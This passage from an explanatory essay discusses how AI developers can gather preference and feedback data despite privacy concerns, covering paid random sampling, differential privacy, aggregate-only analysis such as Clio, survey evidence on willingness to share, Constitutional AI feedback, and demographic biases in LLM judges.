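Lin's solution is to approach a small random sample of people and pay each one well. This suits data used to train a model, because what the model learns from one person improves its predictions for everyone. In an example about pricing smartwatches, a company that bought data from all its customers could afford only $0.27 per item. If it bought from a random 1% and used the data only to build its model, it could afford $16.65, more than three times the price at which 97.5% of people would share even the most expensive item. The calculation optimistically assumes that a model trained on 1% of customers is as good as one trained on all of them.

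The same reasoning applies to collecting ratings for a reward model. With $30,000, a company could offer 30 cents to 100,000 users or $30 to 1,000 users chosen at random. The second offer brings in fewer ratings but should persuade a much larger share of the people who receive it. Some people will still refuse at any price, such as the third of Facebook users who would not sell their list of friends.

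### Differential privacy

Technical protection tries to remove a reason for refusing instead of compensating people for it. The best-known mathematical guarantee is differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It limits how much any result can depend on one person's data:

P(result) ≤ e^ε × P(same result if one person's data were different)

This must hold for every person and every possible result. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means the result reveals less about any individual.

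Suppose a company wants to know how many of 1,000 users have asked a chatbot about debt. Each user's phone tosses a virtual coin and sends the true answer if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user who has asked about debt sends "yes" 75% of the time, and a user who hasn't sends "yes" 25% of the time. Any particular "yes" could therefore have come from a coin toss. One kind of user is at most three times as likely as the other to send any given answer, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

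The company can still estimate the total. If 300 users have asked about debt, it should receive about 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400 yeses. It subtracts the 250 it would expect if nobody had asked, then doubles the remainder to get 300. The typical error is about 27 people, which is tolerable here. But if only ten users had asked about a rare illness, an error of 27 would hide them. Differential privacy therefore obscures small groups the most, and a company is already most likely to miss those groups.

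The company could instead collect everyone's true answers and add noise only to the total. For the same ε, the typical error would be about 1.3 people. But users would have to trust the company with their true answers. In this example, removing the need for trust makes the estimate about 20 times less accurate.

Developers can train models in a similar way, by limiting how far each person's data can change the model and adding noise to every update. This makes it harder to extract one person's secrets from the finished model, but the model also learns less from unusual people. It doesn't stop staff from reading the stored chats, which users in Zou's survey minded more than having their chats used for training.

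### Reporting only aggregates

A company can also study conversations without letting its analysts read them. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users. Analysts can see, for example, how many conversations concerned disputes with landlords, but not who the users were or what they wrote.

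Clio can reveal topics that the feedback data covers poorly. If many users ask about evictions but few rated conversations are about them, the company could write new prompts about evictions and pay a panel to compare answers. Clio's aggregates can guide the collection of preference data but not replace it, because they don't contain the comparisons used to train a reward model.

Unlike differential privacy, this approach offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Its protection depends on Claude noticing every identifying detail and on the minimum group size being large enough. That minimum also hides rare topics, and no analysis of logs can find questions people were afraid to ask.

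### Whether protection persuades people to share

Privacy protection increases the supply of data only if people know about it and believe in it. Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for a 2021 paper on differential privacy. People were more willing to share their data when the kinds of leaks that differential privacy prevents were less likely. But descriptions from companies and the press gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading ideas of what the technique protected. A company could therefore get data from people who misunderstand its privacy guarantee, then lose their trust when they discover the misunderstanding.

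Alizadeh and Gilardi tested a simpler protection, a tool that removed sensitive material from an X archive before it left the person's computer. The tool made no significant difference to people's willingness to sell their data. Many posts on X are already public, so there may have been less to protect than in a chatbot log.

The promise of anonymity had a much larger effect in a Clemson University study, *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg showed each of 157 US adults descriptions of 12 imaginary studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. The descriptions varied in seven ways, including the topic, who ran the chatbot, how long the researchers kept the data, and whether the data would train the model. On average, people agreed to take part in 61% of the studies.

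Anonymity had by far the strongest influence on people's willingness to share their conversations. They were least willing when the researchers would link the conversations to their name and email address, and most willing when nobody could trace the conversations back to them. Asking for consent to later uses of the data also helped, but informing people about those uses worked about as well. When the data were fully anonymous, the consent arrangements mattered little. Whether OpenAI or the US National Science Foundation ran the chatbot made no overall difference, although people were warier of OpenAI when the topic was medical and the data would not train a model.

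People were more willing to take part when their data would be used for training, which surprised the researchers, but the increase was significant only when training would tailor the chatbot's answers to the participant. Training to improve general accuracy made a study seem more useful but did not significantly raise willingness. The effect of personalized training was the weakest of the five significant influences (p = 0.037), so it needs to be replicated. It suggests that people consider what they will personally gain from training, whereas most alignment training improves a model for everyone.

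The choices were hypothetical, and all the participants already belonged to Prolific. The study also measured how people respond to a promise of full anonymity, which is hard to keep for free text. A user's account of an unusual illness in a small town may identify them even without a name. The evidence favours simple promises of anonymity over technical tools, but a chatbot company often can't honestly make the promise that persuades people most.

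### AI-written feedback

The remaining option is for developers to need less data from the public. In AI-written feedback, a model compares answers in place of a human rater. Anthropic published the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it. Developers then train the model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model reads a question, two answers and a principle, and estimates the probability that each answer follows the principle better. Developers use these estimates to train a reward model, just as they would use human choices.

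Suppose the judge compares the two answers about back pain on the principle of choosing the one that asks for less personal information. It might give answer A, which asks for a medical history, a probability of 30%, and the reward model would then score A 0.85 below B. If the principle is instead to choose the advice that best fits the patient, the judge might give A 65%, and A would score 0.62 above B. The judge can apply either principle to a million conversations, but someone has to decide which one matters more here, and trusting and wary people disagree about that.

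The method is fast and cheap, and it can cover subjects that users rarely rate or prefer to keep private. It could therefore make up for missing ratings and, with invented prompts, partly make up for missing conversations.

### Whose judgments the AI reproduces

AI judges can agree with people often on average but much less often with some groups. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which strong judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat. Suppose 60% of the people in a sample are trusting and 40% are wary. A judge that agreed with 90% of the trusting people's choices and 65% of the wary people's would still have an overall agreement of 80%.

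*LLM-as-a-Demographic* looked for such differences in 23 openly available models. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of comments on five-point scales. The researchers compared each model's spread of ratings with the spread among real people in each demographic group. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings came closest to those of White, college-educated raters. They matched men and women about equally well.

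Models that had only learned to predict text were a closer match for White raters than for Black raters, by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was smaller, at 0.047, for models with further training to follow instructions. The first gap is equivalent to moving about 36% of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale, and the second to moving about 19%.

Asking a model to judge as a member of a particular group tended to move its judgments toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. One example shows how a model can stereotype a group. Asked to judge a comment about abortion laws as a woman, Llama 70B gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Of the four real women who rated it, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one found the comment very offensive. None of these instructions described a person's trust in companies, so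 developers have no evidence that a model told to answer as a distrustful user would do any better.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of what is reasonable, a standard that courts often use. The models responded more like older, White, male and more educated people than like others. The differences on single questions were often small, but their direction was consistent across many questions. The result for gender conflicts with *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, and this conflict suggests that the groups a model judge favours depend partly on the task.

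AI judges can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. It also cites research that found judges favour text they wrote themselves. Sana and colleagues ranked their models with an AI judge. Its five rankings of each set of answers agreed well, but that agreement doesn't rule out a bias that all five share.

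Human ratings have flaws too. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which compares preferences across groups in the US and the UK, cites research in which people favoured answers that shared their opinions and were less sensitive to errors, while advanced models put more weight on correctness. People also overlooked factual mistakes when an answer sounded assertive. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore improve feedback on factual accuracy. The case for replacing them is weaker for tact, privacy and disputed values, where the developer is trying to learn people's own preferences.

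### Whether AI feedback makes public trust less important

If a model can write the feedback, a company can lose many of its contributors and still train a well-behaved chatbot. Writing the principles that guide the model's feedback takes far fewer people than rating answers. The constitution that Sana and colleagues used as a standard came from about 1,000 Americans, who proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The result was 75 principles, which a judge could apply to any number of answers. Any major AI company, even one that many people distrust, could recruit a representative group of that size.

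But people have to supply the principles, and if wary people decline to take part, a small group can leave them out just as a large data set can. General principles also don't specify what "respectful" or "helpful" means in each case. The AI judge's interpretation comes partly from earlier human data, so gaps in those data can carry over to new models. Anthropic's original method used AI feedback only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

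Companies also need people to check the judge. In the example with 80% overall agreement, suppose about 43 trusting and 43 wary people each judged one pair of answers. This test would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 90% and 65% agreement. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% would take about 290 people from each group. The company would need to repeat the test for every subject on which it suspected the groups differ.

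These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of conversations that companies now collect, so AI feedback reduces how much data a company needs from the public. But the company still needs to hear from distrustful people, because a test that includes only trusting people would miss the judge's errors about everyone else.
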